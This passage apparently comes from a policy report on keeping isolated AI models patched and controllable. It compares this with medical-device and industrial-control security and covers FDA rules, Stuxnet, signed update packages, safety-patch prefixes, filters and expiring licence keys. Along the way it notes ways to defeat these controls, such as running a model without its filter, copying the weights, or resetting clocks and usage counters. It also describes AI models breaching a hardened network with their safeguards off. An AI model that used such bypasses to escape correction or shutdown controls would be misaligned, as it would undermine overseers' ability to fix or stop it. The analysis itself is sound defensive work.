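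Even so, Abbott estimated that only a quarter of its active devices had received the update by September 2019, three years after the flaws became public. Some of the others may have been new devices that shipped with the software. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit.

A patient who declines this update is mostly risking their own health, so it makes sense to leave the choice to them and their doctor. The same rate of uptake would be much more worrying for a patch that stopped an AI model from helping people attack others.

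### The insulin pumps that Medtronic had to replace

In June 2019 Medtronic recalled 11 models of its MiniMed insulin pumps, which people with diabetes wear to receive a steady supply of insulin. Someone nearby could connect to a pump wirelessly and change the dose, according to FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

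Medtronic could not fix these pumps with an update, so it offered patients different ones. The American Hospital Association (2019) put the number of U.S. patients using the pumps at an estimated 4,000, but that included only those Medtronic had identified. Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* reports that the company was working with its distributors to find more.

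While patients waited, the FDA told them to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, watch their blood sugar closely and cancel any dose they had not asked for. This leaves much of the security work to people already managing an illness. The agency knew of no one who had been harmed.

The FDA did not say how many patients kept their old pumps. Some had a reason to, because the weak wireless security also let them connect homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically. An offer of a free replacement can fail to get a flawed product out of use if its owners value what the flaw lets them do. People who run an old AI model because it refuses less have a similar reason not to switch.

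Replacing a pump worn outside the body was at least practical. Replacing a pacemaker would have meant surgery, and *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* points out that 465,000 patients would have stayed at risk while Abbott built new devices and surgeons implanted them. Because St. Jude had made pacemakers that could accept new firmware, Abbott could update them instead, which was much safer.

### What section 524B requires

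In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main U.S. law on medical devices. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. According to the agency's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB, Ethernet or serial port is enough, even if technicians use it only briefly for servicing. The agency reasons that if a device can go online, somebody may connect it, whatever its maker intended. The maker of a scanner therefore still has to plan for updates even if a hospital plans to keep the scanner on an air-gapped network.

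The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, including how it will handle reports from outside researchers. The FDA also wants the maker to state in the plan which staff are responsible and how quickly it can get an update to devices in use.

The law requires a maker to fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, without waiting for the next scheduled update. It sets no deadline in days for either. The maker proposes the length of the regular cycle and must justify it, mainly by the harm an attack could do. The FDA contrasts a connected thermometer with a surgical robot, though it warns that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other equipment.

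Finally, the maker must supply a software bill of materials, a list of every software component in the device, including those from other companies. Such lists would have helped in 2019, when researchers found 11 flaws in IPnet, a networking program used in many medical devices. Menon notes that some devices still contained IPnet after its original vendor had stopped supporting it. A hospital with a list for each device can search for the faulty component without asking every manufacturer. The FDA also asks makers to say when support for each component ends and how they would replace it.

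Some of the guidance covers preparations that are hard to make later. Makers should leave spare storage and processing power for future patches, and keep the tools they used to build and test the original product. They should also record how long they take to fix a flaw after identifying it, and how long the fix then takes to reach every device. The sum of these two times approximates exposure time, and for Abbott the second was much longer than the first.

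The FDA can enforce these requirements because manufacturers need its permission to sell. FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) reports that from October 2023 the agency could refuse to accept a submission that lacked the required information. It can also reject a complete submission. In an example from the guidance, a company seeks permission to sell alarm software for a nursing station based on its similarity to an older product. If the new software lacks encryption against a recently discovered threat, and the company's test data do not resolve the concern, the FDA would probably refuse to treat the two products as equivalent.

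Section 524B requires makers to make patches available, but it does not require hospitals to install them. It also sets no minimum support period, which European product law addresses more directly. Most older equipment is left out because, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the requirements do not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. A device authorised earlier is covered only if its maker wants to make a change that needs a new review.

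### Approving changes to an AI model in advance

Security patches are usually routine enough not to need a new FDA review. A change to what a medical AI model does is more likely to need one, because the FDA authorised the model on evidence about a particular version, and that evidence may no longer apply once the maker retrains it. Reviewing every new version from the beginning would be slow, and a maker might delay improvements to avoid the paperwork.

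Congress dealt with this in the same 2022 law by allowing predetermined change control plans. In its original submission, the maker includes a plan that describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes later without asking again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

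Suppose a company sells software that examines CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list. The company expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner whose images look slightly different, so its update plan includes retraining the model on those images. The software will still look only for bleeds in adults.

In the protocol, the company describes how it will collect the new scans and sets aside 800 for testing, 200 of which show a bleed. To pass, the retrained model must find at least 190 of the 200 bleeds and raise no more than 60 false alarms on the other 600 scans. It must also do at least as well as the current version on images from the old scanners. The company includes that test because, according to its risk assessment, the main danger of retraining is that the model gets better on new scanners and worse on old ones.

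Two years later, the retrained model finds 193 bleeds, raises 48 false alarms and does as well as before on the old scanners. The company can release it without a new submission to the FDA, and tells hospitals what has changed. If the model had found only 187 bleeds, the company would have had to keep the old version in use. It could not have lowered the pass mark to 185, because the FDA approved the plan with a pass mark of 190. It also could not use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because that would be a new medical purpose.

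Advance approval removes one source of delay, but a hospital without an outside connection still has to bring in the new version and install it. The method also relies on a test that stays meaningful for years. Unlike bleeds, jailbreaks are rewritten to avoid detection, so a language model could withstand every attack in a two-year-old protocol and fail against one published last week. A plan for a language model would need to include both a fixed list of old attacks and a method for finding new ones.

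The FDA's cybersecurity guidance has a similar limit. It lists a new algorithm among the changes unlikely to affect security, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. This is reasonable for a program that only reads scans, but in a language model, new weights can make jailbreaks easier or harder even if nothing else in the system has changed.

### Who carries the risk when support ends

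In a September 2022 notice, the FBI wrote that medical device hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. It also cited an analysis that found known critical vulnerabilities in 53% of the connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals. That figure suggests that unpatched equipment is normal, though it does not measure how many of the devices an attacker could reach.

According to FDA's *Cybersecurity*, while a device is under support, its maker must watch for security risks and the hospital must protect its network. When support ends, the maker may no longer be able to supply patches, and much of its share of the risk passes to the hospital. The FDA wants makers to have a process for this transfer and to warn customers in advance that it is coming and that the risk will probably grow. It also advises makers to test whether users can carry out any security tasks they are given.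 A large hospital may be able to run a firewall for an unsupported scanner, but a patient probably can't do the same for a device at home.

Hospitals mostly rely on other safeguards to protect unpatched devices. The FDA advised them to keep Hospira's drug pumps off the internet in 2015 and to put GE's patient monitors on a separate network in 2020. Doctors could switch off radio communication in some defibrillators that could not take a 2018 security update.

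Sometimes the update channel itself is insecure. Menon describes an October 2018 FDA warning that the machines doctors use to update Medtronic's heart implants did not check that their connection was secure before downloading software. Medtronic blocked the affected machines from the download network, so a company representative had to bring new software on a USB drive.

The Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate, shows what a hospital risks when a device has no good fix. It came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, and other companies sold it under their own names. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* describes a hidden function that connected to a fixed internet address, which CISA found in all three firmware versions it analysed. The monitor could also send patient data outside the hospital. Claroty, a security company, thought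 poor design was a likelier explanation than a deliberate backdoor, but the danger to a hospital was similar. CISA rated the flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity and warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once.

On 30 January 2025, the FDA published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), a warning about vulnerabilities that had no patch at the time. It told hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. If they relied on watching patients from another room, or could not turn off the wireless connection, it told them to stop using the monitor.

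Contec had a patch by 2 July, five months later. It removes the monitor's networking completely. Hospitals could already disconnect the monitor by pulling out the cable, but the patch is more reliable because staff cannot undo it by plugging the cable back in by mistake. But a nurse who used to watch twenty patients from one desk now has to walk to each bed or use different equipment. The FDA also told patients not to install the patch themselves because it requires specialist skills.

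A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an isolated model may have to offer a similar fix, such as removing the model's access to tools or restricting it to a few approved tasks. Customers will find this easier to accept if they know before buying which functions they could lose.

### What could carry over to AI releases

AI developers and their customers could adopt much of the medical approach by contract, but other parts work only because the FDA can stop a device from being sold.

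| Medical practice | Version for an AI model on a customer's own system | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for finding and fixing flaws | A contact for reports, a delivery route and a named person who can approve a fix | The developer or the customer |
| Routine and urgent patches | New weights on a schedule; urgent filters within days | Both, by contract |
| List of software components | The version and support end date of the weights, filters and serving software | The customer |
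| Spare storage and processing power | Hardware that can also run a larger filter | The customer, when buying the hardware |
| Change plan approved in advance | Agreed tests that allow quick installation of any version that passes | Both, preferably with an independent reviewer |
| Refusal of permission to sell | No delivery until the developer shows how it will fix flaws or limit their harm | A regulator, or a large buyer for its own copies |

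Spare computing capacity is easy to overlook. A server bought to run only the model might be too small to add a filter that needs as much computing power as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. The developer can add machines to a hosted service, but a laboratory with a classified network may need months to buy and approve one.

Agreeing in advance on the tests a corrected model must pass could also have helped the Pentagon and Anthropic, at least before they fell out. The Pentagon could then have installed an urgent fix without negotiating over each version. The agreement would not have addressed its fear of a hidden backdoor.

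A large buyer can insist on most of what the table lists for its own copies, and a defence ministry probably should. But buyers negotiate mainly to protect themselves. A company that wants a cheap model with few restrictions has little reason to pay for patches that protect strangers, and a developer that insists on them may lose the sale to a competitor. A regulator can hold every seller to the same rule. When weights are published openly, there may be no sale or contract, so any such check has to happen before publication.

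The FDA also has an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because it judges each device for a stated medical purpose. For software that detects bleeding, it can ask how many bleeds the software should find and what happens when it misses one. A general language model may write code in one office and answer chemistry questions in the next. Before approving future changes to such a model, a regulator would have to decide which of its many uses to test, and customers would keep finding new ones after delivery.

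## Industrial control systems that run for years without patches

If a bedside monitor has no patch, a hospital can unplug it from the network and keep using it. Power stations, refineries and waterworks have fewer choices, because their computers run machinery that staff can rarely stop. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology in an office. OT controls power grids, pipelines, railways and factories, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

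Most operational technology (OT) works in a loop. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a small industrial computer called a controller compares it with the level staff have set. If the water is too low, the controller starts a pump. Such loops run continuously, and some repeat every few milliseconds. A software fault could burst a pipe or poison a town's water, so operators usually put safety and uninterrupted running ahead of keeping data secret.

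### Why operators leave known flaws in place

NIST says that restarting a plant's control system to install a patch is usually unacceptable, and that operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the operator both need to test the patch first. Suppose a chemical plant stops for maintenance every April, and the vendor publishes a patch in June. Even if staff test it promptly and finish by August, the flaw stays in place until the following April, ten months after the patch was published.

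NIST warns that a patch can remove a vulnerability but create a greater risk to production or safety, for instance by making a control program lose some of its functions. An operator who has shown that a controller closes a valve in time has to show it again after the patch.

The problem is worse because operational technology often lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, while office computers last three to five. Many plants run operating systems that their makers no longer patch, on hardware with too little memory for modern security software. An operator that adds such software without the vendor's approval may lose the vendor's support. AI models go out of date much faster than this equipment. OpenAI released a successor to o3, the model on the Venado supercomputer, about four months after o3 itself. A plant that buys a controller with a built-in language model could be using an obsolete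 model for nearly all of the controller's life.

NIST accepts that patches will be late and asks operators for a documented process covering when to install a patch, how to test it, and which compensating controls will protect the system until it is installed.

### Advisories with nothing to install

Sometimes the vendor offers no patch. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security company's annual report, 25% of the advisories (public notices about flaws) from 2025 came with neither a patch nor any other mitigation. A Dragos press release (2026) gives 26%. The company wrote its own mitigations for 52% of advisories. It sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in finding vendors' advice inadequate, and its summary does not explain which advisories it counted. But even if the true share were half as large, operators would still face many flaws with no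 useful advice from the vendor.

Most of these flaws are not urgent. Dragos also sorted individual vulnerabilities, several of which may fall under one advisory. It judged that 71% could wait for the next maintenance stop or for compensating controls, and that 27% were not worth fixing. Only 3% needed immediate action, or 2% according to slides from Dragos (2026).

The security company EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counted 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities with high or critical severity scores in 2024 and 2025. It found confirmation that attackers had weaponised 29 of them, or 1.3%. The true number is probably higher, since a plant with poor monitoring may never notice an attack. Still, an operator that tried to fix everything with a high score would use most of its scarce outages on flaws that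 nobody was exploiting.

Operators have to know about flaws before they can prioritize them. CISA published a record 508 industrial advisories in 2025, covering 2,155 vulnerabilities, according to Forescout (2026). But only 22% of the vulnerabilities that vendors and national response teams published that year had a CISA advisory. Forescout sells a database that fills this gap. The operator of an isolated AI model would need a similar source of information about jailbreaks, and somebody to pick out the few that matter at that site.

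None of these figures measures how long plants take to install an available patch. That delay is harder to measure from outside the plant, because vendors often don't know when, or whether, customers install their patches.

### Protecting a machine that nobody can patch

Suppose the chemical plant has a ten-year-old controller with a known flaw and no patch. Its engineers can put several compensating controls around it.

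Engineers divide a plant's equipment into zones. Many plants use the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0, for sensors and valves, to 5, for the company's business network. Controllers belong to level 1. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, has operators set a target security level for each zone. Security level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and security level 4 against well-funded attackers with specialist skills. Engineers can therefore protect the controller for a dangerous reactor more strongly than the one for the car park lights.

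Firewalls then limit the traffic between zones. NIST recommends allowing connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an infected office computer at level 4 cannot send commands straight to the controller. It also advises restricting outgoing traffic as strictly as incoming traffic. Malware that gets in may need to contact its owner for instructions, as the SolarWinds backdoor did.

Next, the engineers can install an intrusion prevention system, which compares traffic with the patterns of published attacks and blocks any traffic that matches. The controller still has its flaw, but the known way of exploiting it is blocked. A false alarm could block a genuine command, so NIST suggests placing these systems higher up in the network, away from the machinery. A simpler detection system raises an alert without blocking traffic.

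Industrial traffic is repetitive, which makes unusual commands easier to spot. If a controller receives the same ten commands every day, an eleventh stands out. Prompts to a general language model vary constantly, and attackers can phrase the same harmful request in many ways. Filtering inputs is therefore harder for an unpatched model than for an unpatched controller. A customer can make filtering easier by restricting the model to a few fixed forms of request.

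For stronger protection, the plant can use a one-way link, called a data diode, which might let temperature readings out to the business network but let nothing back in. An AI customer could use one to send usage records to the model's developer. This would restore some of the developer's ability to notice misuse without giving it a way into the customer's network. The customer would have to agree to share the records, and safety patches would still have to come in some other way.

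The plant also needs protection that works after an attacker has reached the controller. A safety system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the process to a safe state if, for example, the pressure passes a limit. NIST notes that plants traditionally kept this system completely separate, but that some modern designs connect it to the main controls. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left the controllers' physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. NIST advises keeping such keys in the "Run" position except during programming.

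The last resort is manual operation. In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring it within hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

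Some plants cut the control network off completely. The best-known attack on such a plant is Stuxnet, malware discovered in June 2010. It sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted responsibility.

The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so people had to carry Stuxnet in, probably on USB drives or engineers' laptops. The security company Symantec traced the infections it had recorded back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet exploited a Windows flaw that let it run as soon as someone opened an infected drive. It then spread from computer to computer, searching for Siemens programming software and a particular arrangement of controllers.

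When Stuxnet found the controllers it was targeting, it changed their code so that the centrifuges spun too fast and later too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

The air gap made the attack much harder. Stuxnet's developers used four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, signed their files with stolen certificates, and knew the plant in detail. Few criminals could have done the same in 2010, so the gap probably kept out nearly everyone else. It could not keep out attackers willing to wait for an employee or contractor to carry the malware inside.

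Stuxnet could also update itself without the internet. When two infected computers connected over a local network, the one with the older version received the newer version from the other, so the attackers needed to get only one new copy into the building to upgrade the rest.

An air-gapped AI site has the same weakness, since someone regularly has to bring in files. A hard drive carrying a corrected model can also carry malware. Banning all portable drives would keep out that malware but also block patches. NIST recommends allowing only authorised media. It also advises operators to get maintenance software directly from the vendor and verify it, such as by comparing checksums, as Google's air-gapped customers do.

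### How well the controls hold up

Evidence on compensating controls comes mostly from security companies' own casework. Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments. Of all the incidents it has handled, 73% involved stolen or compromised credentials for a VPN or a "jump host", the gateways that staff use to reach the plant remotely. Firewalls do little against an intruder who logs in through the approved gateway. According to the Dragos slides, only half of the organisations in its security tests detected any of the testers' activity inside the plant network.

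These organisations had hired Dragos, many of them after something had gone wrong, so they may not be typical. The figures also measure how often operators set up the controls badly, not how much good controls help. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* offers only a general observation about that benefit: intruders moved quickly through undivided networks, and more slowly and noisily through well-designed ones. Operators benefit from the delay and noise only if someone is monitoring the network.

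UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a more precise result from a December 2026 test, though not for an industrial plant. Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, starting without login details and working without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. It had three separate parts, including one for research, where the models had to recover an administrator's credentials (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

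The attack was easier than the designers had intended. They had misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines. The models also had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders, and the network had no patches from September or later. A well-staffed plant might have stopped them. But real plants also have configuration mistakes, and an AI attacker can search for them overnight for less than an engineer's daily wage.

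### How a patch helps attackers

When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new program with the old one to find roughly where the flaw was, and the advisory usually lists the affected products. They can then write an exploit for any machine still running the old version. The patch protects customers who install it quickly, but its release puts a chemical plant that has to wait until April in more danger than before.

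Keeping the flaw secret would not necessarily help the plant, because an operator that knows about a flaw can at least tighten its firewall. In several cases, Dragos told vendors about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere.

Operators now have little time to respond to a newly disclosed vulnerability. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, drawing on Dragos's data, puts the median time from disclosure to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025. An exploit can be public before anyone uses it in an attack, but some groups attack sooner than 24 days after disclosure. One that Dragos calls Sylvanite exploited flaws in Ivanti's VPN products within 48 hours.

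VPN equipment sits at the edge of a network, and a plant can often patch it without stopping production. If the plant patches it within a day, most attackers will have trouble reaching the old controller behind it.

Some operators have left their operational technology (OT) reachable from the public internet. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 20 million industrial-related devices and services visible there. The company sells firewalls, and a visible device is not necessarily vulnerable. But attackers do look for such equipment. Between November 2023 and January 2024, a group linked to Iran broke into at least 75 industrial controllers in the United States, 34 of them in water systems. Many of these controllers were online with their factory passwords, so the attackers did not need an unpatched flaw.

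### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to increase attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that vendors were finding and fixing far more flaws than before. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

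Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Developers cannot recall the open models, although they can close the resold accounts.

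For plants, the main change is that attackers are more likely to find old flaws. An operator may have left a forgotten controller unpatched for ten years because nobody thought an attacker would bother to look for it. That assumption is weaker if software can search thousands of networks with little effort. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch within hours. A plant that schedules outages weeks ahead cannot do this for its controllers, so it will have to rely more on compensating controls and check more often that they work. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

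### Putting AI models into industrial plants

Operators are also adding AI to these plants, often to predict when machines will need repair. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary advice from nine agencies in seven countries on doing this safely.

The agencies want operators to update and validate their models regularly, partly because a model can get worse even without an attack. If a factory changes its raw materials or replaces a pump, the sensor readings may no longer resemble the data the model was trained on. Operators should test a new version on test equipment, then on a realistic copy of the plant, before using it in production.

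The agencies advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They say the contract should specify when AI features can be turned on and off, and leave that control with the operator. They also want vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That would extend security advisories to a model's behaviour. Isolated customers would particularly need these advisories because they cannot see what is going wrong elsewhere.

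The agencies do not explain how a plant with no permanent link to its vendor would receive regular updates. They do suggest sending data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access to the control network. Because the model then runs outside the plant, the operator or vendor can update it as often as necessary while the controllers stay isolated. This suits a model that only gives advice, but it would not work for one that has to adjust a valve within milliseconds.

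Operators should be able to run the plant without the AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting performance and safety limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need a procedure for bypassing the model. The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment themselves. Staff who have not practised manual operation for five years may be unable to take over when the procedure calls for it.

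The advice is strictest on language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Their example of a suitable use is a model that predicts when an industrial generator will fail. If the model is wrong, the company might replace a part too early. If its vendor goes bankrupt or a serious flaw appears, staff can switch the model off and go back to a fixed maintenance schedule. An unpatchable model is much easier to accept in that role than in one where the plant cannot run safely without it.

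## Ways to update, expire or disable a model without a permanent connection

A factory that uses a model only to predict repairs can switch it off and lose little. Other customers depend more heavily on their models, or have models that could harm outsiders. Somebody needs a way to correct or stop those models on networks that the provider cannot reach. The methods for doing this differ most in how much they rely on the customer to carry them out.

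### Carrying in a signed package

To fix an isolated copy, the provider prepares a package containing the new files (weights, a filter or a software fix) and a manifest listing each file's version and hash (a checksum). The provider then signs the manifest with a private key. The site received the matching public key with the original installation, so it can check the signature without contacting anyone.

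Staff carry the package in on a drive and plug the drive into a separate checking computer, which scans for malware, verifies the signature and recalculates each hash. If any hash is wrong, staff reject the whole package. If everything matches, they test the new version on a copy of the system, using a sample of the site's real tasks, before moving users to it. The old version stays on disk so staff can return to it, unless rollback protection prevents them from doing so.

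Updates mainly require staff time and spare hardware from the customer. A site with only one server big enough for the model has to interrupt service to test a replacement. Skipping the tests is risky because retraining can damage abilities that nobody meant to change.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid some of this retesting. The method calculates a range for each weight, such that a model keeps a guaranteed minimum accuracy on its old task if all its weights stay within their ranges. The developer can then retrain the model by any method, as long as it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge. This worked on small image classifiers and on the final layer of text classifiers built on larger language models. But the guarantees weaken as networks get deeper, and they cover only what a score can measure,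 so a laboratory that receives new weights for a large language model still has to test them itself.

This method doesn't make the customer install the package, and a provider such as Google cannot check remotely whether an air-gapped site has met its deadline. Signing keys are another weak point. If a thief steals the provider's key, the provider can warn its connected customers the same day, but an isolated site might accept the thief's packages for months. The site could require a second signature, say from a ministry that tests each release, so that one stolen key would not be enough to get a package accepted.

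### A patch of a few megabytes

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) describes a much smaller kind of fix. Its patch for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, is 4.71 MB, while the whole model is about 13 GB. The patch adds a prefix to every prompt without changing the model's weights.

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A written instruction such as "give safe answers" becomes a short series of vectors. The patch is a series of 50 vectors, but training sets their values directly, so they need not correspond to any words. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in this version of Llama 2, so the patch has 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% as many as the model.

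To find good values for the patch, the researchers need a second model that already behaves better. Ideally, the patch would make the old model give every possible next word the same probability as the safer model does, but the safer model's owner may not share those probabilities, so the researchers use only its written answers. In the first stage, they train the patch to make the old model imitate these answers. In the second, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to make the safer answer more likely and the other less likely. Used alone, the first stage barely reduced toxic language, though the text stayed fluent, and the second reduced toxicity but spoiled the writing.

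Training a patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 96 for the safer model. A provider that already had a safer model to copy could therefore have a patch ready on the day it learned of a flaw. The safer model can come from a different family, which helps a provider that no longer develops the old family.

The researchers tested Llama 2 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, with 25 attempts at each. The unpatched model gave at least one toxic answer to 99.2% of the prompts. A written instruction to be safe reduced this to 83.1%, and the patch reduced it to 12.5%. Another set of patches taught three models to refuse harmful requests. Before patching, the models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of the 320 test requests, and afterwards they gave none. The patched models also resisted three jailbreak methods that had always worked on the unpatched ones.

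The refusal results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers had first trained those models to be unusually compliant, so the patches restored a behaviour that most released models already have. One jailbreak method got only five tries at each request, whereas somebody with an isolated copy can keep trying for months. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and it is unclear how well 50 vectors would steer a much larger one. With the toxicity patch, two models scored almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge, but a third, Aya 23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

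Patches also undo one another. In a separate experiment, a toxicity patch brought the share of prompts with a toxic answer down to 43%. After Arif and colleagues trained the same patch to reduce gender bias and then to refuse harmful requests, the share rose to 85%. It was 93% when they added a new patch for each problem and kept the earlier ones, and 99% when they averaged three finished patches. The model with the averaged patch also refused fewer harmful requests than the unpatched model. A provider therefore has to retest all the old fixes each time it sends a new patch.

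The small size matters most for phones and other devices with slow connections. It matters less at an air-gapped site, where a courier can carry 13 GB as easily as 4.71 MB. The site benefits because the patch leaves the original weights unchanged, so staff can remove a bad patch at once, though they can remove a good one just as easily. Before delivery, the provider should make sure that the software running the model accepts this kind of patch.

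### Filters that staff can replace

A local filter runs at the site as a separate program from the main model. The provider sends a new filter file, and staff swap it for the old one. Filters suit urgent fixes because a single successful example of a jailbreak can be enough to train a filter, as Peng and colleagues found.

The filter uses some of the customer's computing power and blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. If a hospital's staff send 10,000 prompts a day and a new filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, they would get 40 unexplained refusals a day, some of them perhaps about drug doses. The hospital could first spend a day or two only recording what the filter would have blocked, then report the mistakes to the provider before switching it on, but the jailbreak would keep working during that time.

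Some on-premises products already have a suitable place for a filter. Sambi says Google's gateway automatically chooses a model for each request based on cost, speed and accuracy. With a similar rule based on risk, a site could send chemistry questions to a weaker model until the main one is fixed.

A filter checks only the requests that pass through it, so an administrator who can start the model without the filter, or copy the weights to another machine, can bypass it.

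### A key that lasts 90 days

Packages, patches and filters take effect only if the customer acts, whereas an expiring key stops the model unless the customer renews the key. The provider delivers the weights encrypted, with a licence file containing the key, the serial number of the customer's machine, the model version and an end date. A licence program on the machine checks the provider's signature and the date, then unlocks the weights. After the end date, the program erases the key and unloads the model.

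Suppose a hospital's first key works for 90 days, from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The provider delivers the next key, which covers 1 April to 29 June, on 1 March so that a late courier does not shut down the hospital's system. The key is small enough to print as a QR code, so nobody has to plug in a drive that might carry malware.

On 2 March the provider discovers a dangerous flaw and stops issuing keys for this version. The hospital already has what it needs to run the model until 29 June, so a 90-day key can leave a flawed model running for another 119 days. If the provider had discovered the flaw on 30 May, just before the next delivery, the hospital would have had only 30 days left. The average over the whole cycle is about 75 days.

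Delivering each key only a week early would cut the average to about 52 days but leave the hospital less time to deal with a lost delivery. With 30-day keys delivered a week early, the average would be about 22 days, but the hospital would need 12 deliveries a year instead of four. Even 22 days is far too slow for a flaw that lets one person do great harm in an afternoon. Expiry is better suited to stopping a flawed version from running for years.

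The provider can also make renewal conditional on installing a correction. If it issues the June key only for the corrected version, the hospital has to install that version or lose access to the model. This helps the provider enforce an installation deadline without any connection to the site.

The scheme depends on a trustworthy clock. An isolated machine cannot check the time over the internet, and an administrator who can set its clock back to February can keep using the first key. The provider could put the clock in a tamper-resistant chip with its own battery, or count hours of use instead of dates, so that a 90-day key would allow 2,160 hours. But if the machine keeps that count in an ordinary file, an administrator can save a copy of the disk on the first day and restore it on the last to reset the count. The count therefore has to be stored in hardware that can only increase it.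 A clock fault can also lock out an honest customer, for example if the chip jumps ahead to 2030.

A shutdown in the middle of critical work could do more harm than the flaw, so the licence program should warn staff weeks ahead and let running tasks finish. The hospital could also hold a sealed emergency code that extends the key once, by 14 days, and leaves a permanent record of its use. The code can lengthen the exposure time by up to 14 days, but it keeps the system running if a snowstorm or courier strike delays the next key. A third party, such as an escrow company, could hold the means to issue keys in case the provider goes bankrupt.

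After expiry, a fallback mode should keep the basic functions going. The hospital might lose the general assistant but keep a small transcription model and its ordinary record search, neither of which needs the expired weights. Putting a stricter filter on the same weights would be easier, but anyone who could remove the filter would get the dangerous model back. The hospital should practise working in fallback mode before it has to, preferably with an announced test during a quiet week.

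### Weights that open only on approved hardware

An expiry date is useless once somebody has an unencrypted copy of the weights. To prevent copying, a provider can use a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and its administrators. The industry calls this approach *confidential computing*.

Remote attestation is meant to prove to the provider that the environment is genuine before it sends a key. When the protected software starts, the hardware measures it, in effect by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The provider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If the customer has removed a filter or altered the licence program, the measurements differ and the provider withholds the key.

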